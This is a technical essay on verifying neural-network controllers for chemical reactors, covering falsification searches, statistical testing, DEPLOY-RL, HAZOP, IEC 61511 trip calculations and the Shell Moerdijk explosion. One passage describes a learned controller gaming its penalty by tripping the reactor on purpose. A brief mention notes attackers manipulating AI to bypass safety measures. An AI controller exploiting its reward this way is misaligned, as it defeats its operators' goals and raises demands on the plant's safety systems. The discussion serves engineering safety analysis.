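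A search that finds no failures shows only that the runs it tried were safe. It leaves gaps between those runs, whereas a proof over a region covers every set of readings in that region. Published comparisons show how often searches miss failures.

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, tried four search methods on nine simulated systems, including a reactor that releases heat. Each method made 30 attempts on each controller, with up to 300 runs per attempt. In 100 random simulations, the reactor's conventional MPC controller performed about as well as its three learned controllers. The searches found violations of the MPC controller's requirement in 28 to 30 of each method's 30 attempts, but found none for the learned controllers.

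The learned controllers may simply have been better. But the methods were designed for conventional controllers, and Song and colleagues doubt that these methods suit learned ones. Their results for a car engine's fuel controller support this doubt. Two of the four methods broke a learned version but not the conventional one. One of them succeeded in all 30 attempts, after about seven runs on average, and the other in 10. The remaining two methods broke the conventional controller, in 9 and 11 attempts, but never the learned one.

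An annual competition shows the same thing with newer tools. One of its problems is a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, which has to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that a tool called FReaK found a failure in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average. FReaK fits a simple model to the runs so far, calculates which run should come closest to breaking the requirement, tries that run on the real simulation and refits the model. The other tools used on this problem found no failures in up to 1,500 runs per attempt.

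One of those tools, Part-X, also estimates what share of the possible inputs would cause a failure. Its upper limit for that share, at 95% confidence, was zero to the precision reported. Teams could choose the shapes of their input signals, so FReaK may have found the failure among shapes that Part-X never sampled. An engineer who had only the Part-X result would have had no warning of the failure.

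FReaK did not enter the 2026 competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight tools, none of which broke the condenser's requirement. Anyone who read only the 2026 results could think that the controller had no known failure.

Failures found in simulation also need checking. The organisers rerun the inputs that each team submits, and they could not confirm some of the failures. In some cases, the tool had checked the signals only at separate moments, not in between.

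### How many runs without a failure

Random runs can support a statement about probability. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Observing no failures in 3,000 runs supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1% per run. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that Corso and colleagues give, requires about 1.8 million runs without a failure to support the same claim.

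By the same rule, engineers need about 30,000 simulated plant-years without an event to support a claim of no more than one event in 10,000 plant-years. If the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, that takes 30 years on one processor or 11 days on 1,000 processors. If it runs only ten times faster, the run takes three years on 1,000 processors. Brandner and Lucia say that detailed models of chemical processes are often too complex to generate even the data that reinforcement learning needs.

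Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that standard statistical methods require excessive testing, and that extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults does not avoid this.

The simulated years also have to resemble real ones, which faster computers would not ensure. The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as real use. Suppose the network fails only when a thermometer sticks, and one sticks every 100 years in the simulator but every 10 years on the plant. Then 30,000 simulated years without a failure support a limit of one event in 1,000 plant-years, ten times worse than the engineers think.

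Littlewood and Wright also consider what happens after a test finds a failure. Normally, programmers of safety-critical software have to remove the fault and then test the software again for a long period without a failure. Retraining a network can change its response to any set of readings, so runs from before the retraining provide little evidence about the retrained network.

The runs in a directed search are not independent, because the optimiser chooses each one based on the earlier ones. All 3,000 runs may be close to one warm-feed corner. Because the runs do not sample the plant's ordinary conditions in their real proportions, 200 failures would not mean that the plant's failure rate is 200 in 3,000, and the rule of 3/*n* does not apply if no run fails.

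Engineers can still favour dangerous conditions if they correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. They draw runs from a harsher distribution *q* instead of the real one *p*, and give each failure a weight of *p*/*q*:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb 1[x_i\ \text{fails}]$$

Suppose the reactor's feed is unusually warm on 1% of days, and the engineers make it warm in half of 1,000 runs. Each failure with warm feed then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 30 of the warm runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.06% per run. If the feed had been warm in only the usual 1% of runs, the 1,000 runs would probably have contained no failures.

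This estimate depends on the 1%, which has to come from plant records. It also misses any failure in conditions that have zero probability under the harsher distribution.

When nobody knows the probabilities, engineers can measure how evenly their runs fill the space of conditions and stop when new runs add little coverage. Suokas found that HAZOP has no such stopping rule. On the reactor, 121 runs cover every whole-degree combination of feed and coolant temperature in the chosen ranges. But these runs are complete only for two disturbances that stay constant for 12 hours, and none includes a stuck thermometer.

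### DEPLOY-RL

A directed search and a statistical guarantee can work together if engineers keep their runs separate. DEPLOY-RL, the test that decides before start-up whether to deploy a controller, works this way. Jang and colleagues give each simulated run a score:

$$f=1-\Big(0.5\,v+0.3\,c+0.2\,\frac{t}{H}\Big)$$

Here *v* is the rate at which the controller violates its limits, *c* measures how bad the worst outcomes are, and *t*/*H* is the time it takes to recover as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. The method calls a controller unsafe if it would fail in more than 5% of the conditions that the plant expects, and it works in four steps:

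1. It simulates the controller under varying stresses, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. It favours conditions where the predicted score is close to 0.8, where the prediction is uncertain, and which the plant is likely to meet.
2. A small neural network uses the results to estimate the controller's risk of being unsafe.
3. It adds a safety margin to the estimate. Jang and colleagues set the margin with 500 other controllers, whose true failure rates they measured in fresh runs drawn from the expected conditions.
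4. It deploys the controller if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the estimate alone is above 5%. In between, it abstains.

In simulations of the paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman chemical benchmark, DEPLOY-RL needed 152 runs per controller to reach its 4.4% rate of unsafe approvals. The closest competing method needed 185, and two others needed 280 and 320.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the 4.4%. Averaged over many controllers, the chance that a controller is both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. If the method approved half of the controllers, up to 20% of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

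The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used to set the margin. A company that trains 50 controllers and submits the best one breaks this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list such selection as a violation. The guarantee is an average, so it doesn't apply specifically to the one network that a company wants to install.

Jang and colleagues also measured how the share of unsafe approvals changes when real conditions differ from the assumed mix of 70% normal and 30% stressed. It rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions shifted by 10%, and to 19.4% when they shifted by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%. The researchers say the guarantee applies to the simulator and recommend also running the controller in shadow mode on the plant.

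The statistical model that guides the search handles about five to ten kinds of stress. The reactor's network has 20 sensors, and each could stick, drift or read high. Engineers would have to omit or group most of these faults, and an omitted fault does not affect the verdict.

The 5% threshold is far looser than process safety requires. The simulated runs last eight hours on the paper machine and 48 hours on the chemical benchmark. A controller that ran continuously and failed in 5% of such runs would fail about 55 times a year on the paper machine and 9 times a year on the benchmark. A target of one event in 10,000 years is roughly 90,000 to 550,000 times stricter.

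The comparison is harsh, because a run fails by scoring low, which may involve no danger. On the paper machine, for example, the "safety" limits concern the weight and moisture of the paper. But the scoring can also hide danger, since a run that spent 30% of its time outside the limits would still pass, with a score of 0.85, if the other two penalties were zero. DEPLOY-RL is useful for choosing which controllers deserve a trial and can supply failed runs for a HAZOP team to study, but it cannot estimate how likely a reactor is to overheat.

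### Simulating combinations for the HAZOP team

Falsification starts from a requirement and searches for conditions that break it. A team can also start from the HAZOP worksheet and simulate what happens when its entries occur together. *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* (Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues, 2024) does this for a polystyrene plant. The paper addresses the usual HAZOP practice of considering one failure at a time and ignoring its size.

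They used a process simulator to vary the causes of deviations systematically, alone and in combination, and ranked the resulting scenarios by how severe their consequences were. They then trained neural networks on the results to predict the outcome of new combinations and sort them into three levels of severity. A HAZOP team can therefore get a prediction for almost any combination of causes, at almost any size, during the meeting without waiting for a simulation.

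Suppose the team lists ten causes of deviation for the reactor, such as a worn coolant pump or warm feed, and tries four sizes of each. That makes 40 single deviations, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples. A computer could simulate all of them overnight. If each simulation took ten seconds, 100 processors would simulate the coking unit's 236,328 pairs of causes in under seven hours, provided the simulator could represent all the causes.

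The simulation should include the actual controller, because the controller can turn a harmless disturbance into a dangerous one, as it did in the Bratislava reactor. The predicting network is an approximation, and it will be least reliable where a small change in one cause moves the outcome from one severity level to the next. The team most needs accurate predictions there, so it could use the network to find combinations of causes near those boundaries and then run the simulator on them.

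With this approach, the team doesn't have to work out the consequences, but people still have to list the causes. Ten listed causes produce 8,440 scenarios, none of which involves a cause missing from the list.

### From a failed run to a worksheet row

The team has to turn the numbers from a failed run into a deviation-list entry that covers more than one case. In run 4, the feed was 10 °C too warm and the coolant was supplied at 27 °C. The engineers can first remove these disturbances one at a time. With normal feed, the tank stays at or below 100 °C even when the coolant supply is at 30 °C, so warm feed is necessary for the failure. With coolant at its usual 20 °C, the requirement fails only when the feed is more than about 13 °C too warm.

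Next, they can rerun the case with a constant coolant flow, as Danko and colleagues did. The tank then peaks at 102.8 °C instead of 111.3 °C, so the network's response accounts for about 8 °C of the rise and the entire breach.

The team then has to look for the worst version of the failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. Run 4 stops at 111 °C, which the tank would survive even if the trip failed. If the feed can be 20 °C too warm while the coolant supply is at 30 °C, the same failure takes the tank to 132 °C, where only the trip prevents damage. The team would have recorded the wrong judgement if it had copied the first failure into the worksheet.

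The resulting row might be:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flow of coolant while the feed is warm | The network cuts coolant as the feed temperature rises | Demand on the trip; above 130 °C with very warm feed and coolant, damage unless the trip works | High-temperature alarm; independent trip at 110 °C | Retrain; hand over to the PID loop when the feed is more than 5 °C too warm |

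The search has added a cause for "less flow of coolant", which was already on the list. It also changes the row for "more temperature" in the feed line. The original HAZOP would have listed the temperature controller as a safeguard there, because a PID loop opens the coolant valve when the tank warms, but this network makes the deviation worse.

The engineers should keep the failed run and repeat it, along with similar runs, after every retraining. Passing these runs shows that the network no longer fails in this particular way, but retraining may have introduced other failures, so the engineers also have to start the search again.

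### Chemistry that the simulator leaves out

A search in simulation can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. Any simulator of the Moerdijk reactor built before the explosion would have treated ethylbenzene as inert, so an optimiser could have tried any number of warm-up procedures without producing the reaction that destroyed the reactor.

Ordinary checks on a simulator do not reveal such a gap. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that help a simulated chemical process recover from faults, describes a suite of 178 automated tests, including checks that the material balance holds during leaks and feed changes. Cutting the simulator's time step to a quarter changed the tested temperatures by only about 0.001 °C. Such tests confirm that a simulator solves its equations accurately, but they cannot show that the equations include every reaction. The study limits its safety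 findings to that simulator and the faults defined in it.

Comparing the simulator with plant data helps, but most of that data comes from normal operation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about extremes, and that anyone making a safety claim should check them. Its example is delay in communication networks. Engineers can record many long delays there, but a chemical company has few records of its reactor at 130 °C, a temperature it tries to avoid.

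Suppose the invented reactor has a side reaction that nobody has modelled. At 90 °C it adds 1% to the heat, which raises the tank's temperature by 0.7 °C. Engineers who calibrated the simulator would probably attribute this to the cooling surfaces. If the side reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C, it adds 16% at 130 °C. In the worst version of the warm-feed case, where the simulated tank settles at 132 °C, the real tank would not settle, because the side reaction would add heat faster than the coolant could remove it.

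No search on that simulator would find the runaway, and running more simulations would only make the engineers more confident. Chemists could find it by heating a sample of the tank's contents in the laboratory, if someone thought to request the test.

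## Relying on an independent safety instrumented system

A thermometer in the real tank registers heat whatever produces it, including a reaction that the simulator leaves out and that no search in simulation can find. This is the best argument for leaving the network's errors off the worksheet and relying on the trip.

The reactor's trip follows one measurement and one rule, regardless of why the network closed the coolant valve. The team can write one row for "more temperature", name the trip as the safeguard and leave the causes unspecified. Engineers can test the trip by feeding it a false high reading and checking whether its valves move, but they have no equally simple test for the network.

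The argument holds even for the network's worst actions. In the crude heat balance, a full tank with the feed valve wide open and the coolant valve shut warms by 1.5 °C a minute. It would take 13 minutes to warm from 110 °C, where the trip is set, to 130 °C, where damage begins, and a trip acts within a minute or two. The network can't stop the trip, because the trip has its own valves.

### What IEC 61511 requires

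IEC 61511, first published in 2003 and revised in 2016, is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Under the standard, a company assesses its hazards, decides which need a trip and works out how reliable each trip must be. It then designs, tests and maintains each trip to meet that requirement.

The standard grades reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses a different measure for a trip that has to act more than once a year:

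| Level | Demands at most once a year: chance that the trip fails on a demand | More frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The ordinary control system must be separate enough from the safety trip that its faults cannot stop the trip from working. If a thermometer or valve failure would upset normal control and so require the trip to act, the trip may not use that device unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

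IEC 61511 also limits how much a company may rely on the ordinary control system. Unless the company builds that system to the standard, it may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If the control system also performs a protective function, the company may count on that function to cut the risk by at most a factor of ten.

Engineers usually round the first limit to one failure in ten years. The *CHEF Manual* (2020), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' process safety centre (CCPS), uses that figure for a failed level controller. The limit is the best performance a company may claim, and the reactor's network has no operating record to support that claim.

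### A calculation for the reactor

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the yearly number of demands, *D*, by the probability that the trip fails on a demand:

$$f = D\times P_{\text{fail}}$$

Suppose the company will tolerate one runaway in 10,000 years, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, which puts it at the very top of SIL 2. The two controllers then compare as follows:

| Controller | Demands a year | Runaways a year | Compared with the target |
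|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ | Just met |
| Network | 1 | 1 × 0.001 = 10⁻³ | Ten times too high |

The PID loop meets the target only if nothing else ever places a demand on the trip. The worksheet also lists a failed coolant pump and a blocked strainer. If each of those causes a demand once in ten years, the total, including demands from the PID loop, is 0.3 a year, and the runaway frequency is three times the target. CCPS gives a similar example, in which two ways of overfilling a tank share the same protection, and explains how to correct for it. It adds that analysts typically ignore the correction when they work only in powers of ten.

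The company could compensate for the network's factor of ten by installing a trip that fails once in 10,000 demands, at the top of SIL 3. A runtime monitor with a fallback controller might do it more cheaply. IEC 61511 allows a tenfold credit for protection in the ordinary control system, so the calculation becomes 1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴, which meets the target again. But the credit applies only if the fault that caused the network's error doesn't also affect the monitor, so the monitor needs its own measurements and should run on separate hardware.

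The weakest number in the table is the network's rate of one demand a year, which is a guess. Operating experience could replace the guess, but slowly. By the rule of 3/*n*, a company needs 30 years without a demand before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year. After one year without a demand, it can say only that the rate is below three a year.

### More than one demand a year

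The multiplication stops working when demands are frequent. A trip that fails once in 1,000 demands does not normally toss a coin each time. It breaks at some moment, perhaps because a valve seizes, and stays broken until a test or a demand reveals the fault. If engineers test the trip once a year and it breaks at a rate of λ a year, it is broken for half a year on average after each failure, so

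$$P_{\text{fail}}\approx\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

For the reactor's trip, λ is therefore 0.002, or one breakdown in 500 years. If demands arrive at random, the runaway frequency with yearly tests is

$$f=\lambda\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-D}}{D}\right)$$

With few demands, this is almost the same as the simple product. With many, a demand nearly always arrives before the next test, so every breakdown of the trip leads to a runaway and *f* approaches λ:

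| Demands a year | Runaways in 10,000 years, simple product | Runaways in 10,000 years, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 |

IEC 61511 switches to failures per hour when demands on the trip come more than once a year, because how often the trip fails matters most then.

The result helps a company that doesn't know how often its network will go wrong. Even if a demand immediately followed every breakdown of the trip, there would be only 20 runaways in 10,000 years. To meet the target under that worst-case assumption, the trip would have to break down 20 times less often, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. That rate is near the strictest end of SIL 3, while the present trip, at 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, is in SIL 2.

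A factor of 20 is expensive to achieve, though. A second, identical trip isn't quite enough if, say, one breakdown in ten has a cause that affects both trips, such as a bad batch of valves. Those shared breakdowns alone would allow two runaways in 10,000 years. The company would need a second trip of a different kind, perhaps one that measures pressure and uses another make of valve.

Testing more often meets the target only if the tests themselves don't disable the trip for too long. With monthly tests and one demand a year, the formula gives 0.8 runaways in 10,000 years, which is within the target. But if technicians have to disconnect the trip for an hour during each test while the reactor runs, it is out of action for 12 hours a year. That is 0.14% of the time, more than the 0.1% that the original trip was allowed in total.

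The company would also lose production each time the trip acted, so it would soon remove a network that tripped the reactor every week. The most troublesome case is probably a network that trips it once or twice a year. Operators might tolerate that, but the runaway frequency would still be several times too high.

### Tests of independence

All of these figures assume that a demand is no more likely when the trip is broken than at any other time. CCPS warns that "absolute independence is not truly achievable", because the same maintenance staff, power supply and calibration instruments serve the whole plant. For example, a technician might calibrate both the controller's thermometer and the trip's with the same faulty instrument, causing a control failure and disabling the trip. If one control failure in 100 happened this way, then at 0.1 control failures a year, this path alone would cause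 one runaway every 1,000 years, ten times the target frequency. Even one such control failure in 1,000 would double the frequency of runaways.

A PID loop reads one thermometer, so a team can quickly check that the trip uses a different one. The network reads 20 measurements, and engineers may add the trip's thermometer to improve control, since it is accurate and already installed. If that thermometer later sticks at a low reading, the network may cut the coolant, and the trip will not act because it relies on the same reading. The team would have to check the network's inputs again whenever someone retrains it.

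The reactor's trip has its own coolant valve, but the coolant probably comes from the same pump that supplies the controller's valve. If that pump fails, the trip can only stop the feed. Maintenance budgets can also be a shared cause of failure. Leveson points to Bhopal, where poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many separate protections, and the plant had switched off some of them, including the refrigeration.

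A learned controller can create more demands on the trip by running the process closer to it, without affecting the trip's equipment at all. Suppose a hotter tank makes more product, and the cost function has no penalty for temperatures below 110 °C. Training will push the temperature up, perhaps to 105 °C. Coolant flow has to fall by 22% to send the tank toward the trip from 90 °C, but by only 6% from 105 °C. Small disturbances that never mattered under the PID loop, such as a partly blocked strainer or a hot afternoon, then become demands.

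The network could learn to trip the reactor on purpose if the simulator ends a run when the trip acts and adds no penalty. Training minimizes a penalty that builds up every minute, so a run that trips early would collect less of it than one that carries on. Engineers can prevent this with a large penalty for each trip, and they can keep the reactor away from 105 °C with the limits on the network's operating envelope.

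IEC 61511 requires companies to compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed. If the assumed rate of 0.1 a year were right, the chance of two demands in the network's first year would be about one in 200. A company that saw two should stop using the figure, and probably the network too, until it knows why there were so many.

CCPS also requires a protective layer to act in time, and the worst case for this reactor is a buildup of unreacted feed. Suppose the network has let the tank run cold, so that an hour's feed is still unreacted when something warms the contents to 110 °C. If that feed then reacts within ten minutes, it releases enough heat to warm the tank by 60 °C. The trip stops the feed, which no longer helps, and opens the coolant to, say, twice the normal flow. By the heat balance, the tank still passes 130 °C after about six minutes and reaches 140 °C after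 ten, even though every part of the trip has worked.

### A hazard without a trip

A second trip could easily prevent the cold-tank runaway by stopping the feed whenever the temperature falls below, say, 80 °C. The company will install it only if someone has listed "less temperature" as a cause of a later runaway. With the old PID loop, the team may have reasonably dismissed that entry, because the loop would never have held the tank cold for an hour.

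The argument for the trip is partly circular, because the trip was supposed to remove the need for a complete list, but the company chose its trips from a list. IEC 61511 begins with the hazard assessment, and a hazard that the assessment misses gets no trip and no integrity level. Raising the existing trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3 does not protect against the missed hazard.

Still, this approach is less circular than it looks, because the team has to list only the plant's dangerous states, as it would for a runtime monitor, and not why the network might reach them. A trip on temperature, pressure or level also catches some hazards that nobody listed, provided they affect that measurement early enough. For example, an unknown side reaction that gives off heat would still raise the measured temperature. How much protection this gives depends on how early the measurement has to change, which an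 accident at a plant without a learned controller illustrates.

### Shell Moerdijk

The Moerdijk explosion came after ethylbenzene reacted with fresh catalyst in two reactors that operators were warming. Gas and liquid from each reactor went to a vessel that separated them, and the gas from the second vessel went to a flare. If liquid filled more than 87% of that vessel, an automatic trip closed the gas outlet. The Dutch Safety Board reconstructed the evening from the plant's computer logs in Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015):

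| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:56 | Operators begin heating |
| 21:47 | High liquid level; the trip closes the gas outlet |
| 22:07 | The operator resets the trip and the outlet can open |
| 22:16 | High level again; the trip closes the outlet a second time |
| 22:26 | The level has fallen and the system allows a reset, but nobody resets it |
| 22:45 | Pressure has crept up to 7.8 bar |
| 22:47:58 | A high-temperature trip acts in the first reactor |
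| 22:48:03 | The operator gets an alarm for high pressure |
| 22:48:26 | The second reactor explodes |

The level trip worked as its designers intended both times. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, asks whether anyone had noticed that two requirements conflicted, since the plant had to keep liquid out of the flare and also let gas reach it. Peter Marsh, a refining consultant, calls the level trip's design inadequate (Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*). Opening the outlet might not have saved the reactor in the last two minutes, when the pressure rose from about 7 bar to bursting point, but gas had been collecting behind the closed valve for half an hour.

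The other protections were designed for other accidents. The relief valves opened at 31 bar, and their designers had sized them for a faulty hydrogen valve, which could have raised the pressure to about 35 bar. The reactors could withstand at least 93 bar. The designers had estimated that a runaway would add only a few bar, so the emergency depressurizing system needed an operator to start it and took up to half an hour. According to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, starting it would probably have made no difference.

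Shell had added the high-temperature trip after a restart in 1999, when too much hydrogen went in too fast and the reactor reached about 200 °C. The 2014 reaction involved no hydrogen, but the trip still acted, so a trip on a general measurement did catch a hazard missing from the list, though only 28 seconds before the explosion. The reaction had started in dry patches among the catalyst pellets, and the few thermometers in the reactors were not close enough to detect the heat there.

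Shell's safety reviews missed the reaction. Shell used HAZOP among other methods, but its 1997 review of this unit was a desk safety review. That review covered failures during production and during the hydrogen treatment of the catalyst, but left out the warming step as harmless. The plant's 2000 safety report described ten accident scenarios, none of them an exploding reactor. A review of chemical reactions in 2010–2011 treated ethylbenzene only as something that burns. Testing the combination would have revealed the hazard, but Shell's experimental programme on runaway reactions did not include it. *Boom what happened*, from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, reports a talk in which a Shell safety engineer explained that the company had not tested it because it considered the liquid inert.

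Shell had earlier warnings. The new catalyst contained up to 5% of a reactive form of chromium, compared with 0.1–0.2% before. The supplier's data sheet showed the change, but Shell missed it. In 2010, a similar Shell unit in Nanhai, China, had a runaway reaction during warming and reached more than 685 °C. Its operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators attributed the runaway to leaking hydrogen and did not look into the operators' suspicion.

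The Moerdijk accident is evidence that a plant with good trips still needs a hazard list. The plant had several layers of protection, all chosen for hazards people had thought of, and one of them made an unlisted hazard worse. The accident is much weaker evidence that a hazard list can never be complete, because a cheap laboratory test would have revealed the missing hazard.

A team can guard against that last problem by giving each trip its own rows in the worksheet. CCPS notes that a protective layer can create a new scenario by working, as when a relief valve saves a vessel by releasing its contents into the air. On the reactor, the trip stops the feed and chills the tank. If the network is still running, it may respond to the falling temperature by opening its own feed valve wide, which has no effect while the trip's valve is shut. When an operator resets the trip, feed pours into a cold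 tank and unreacted material starts to collect. The worksheet entry is "more feed after a reset", and the safeguard is to hand control to the PID loop, with the feed valve at a low setting, whenever the trip acts.

### Standards and guidance on AI near safety functions

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has no rules specific to machine learning. A network that sets valves counts as part of normal control, so the separation rule and the limit of one failure in 100,000 hours apply to it as they do to a PID loop. For software inside a trip, the 2010 edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only one use of AI, but a company proposing a neural network as the trip itself would still struggle to meet the standard's demands for traceable requirements and design.

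CISA's voluntary December 2025 guidance gives examples of what AI can do at the level of local controllers. One is "maintaining a known safe state", which comes close to the job of a safety system. The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include fixed, hand-written logic, and it puts a class of safety instrumented systems in that category. A claim that AI already performs safety functions in plants may therefore refer to conventional logic with no learning in it.

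CISA also warns that attackers can manipulate AI models, data and software to bypass functional safety measures. This adds another shared cause of failure, because an intruder who reaches the learned controller's computer might also reach the safety trip's computer if the two are connected. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of safety systems since 2016. If engineers want the controller's computer to record what the trip does, a one-way link from the trip to that computer is safer than a two-way link.

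The guidance lists two effects of AI on operators that bear on the trip. False alarms add to their mental load, and those who depend on AI can lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Leveson expects AI in process control to make supervising automation even harder for operators, and she counts overreliance on protection systems among the deeper causes of accidents. At Moerdijk, the panel operator and the team leader were both restarting this unit after a catalyst change for the first time, and they missed a reset.

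The most useful classification for the reactor comes from *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), a technical report published in 2024. It distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI used only to develop one, AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and AI separate enough to have no effect. A network that runs the tank at 105 °C belongs in the group with indirect effects because it changes how often the trip has to act. A company might wrongly put it in the last group because the trip has its own thermometer, logic and valves.
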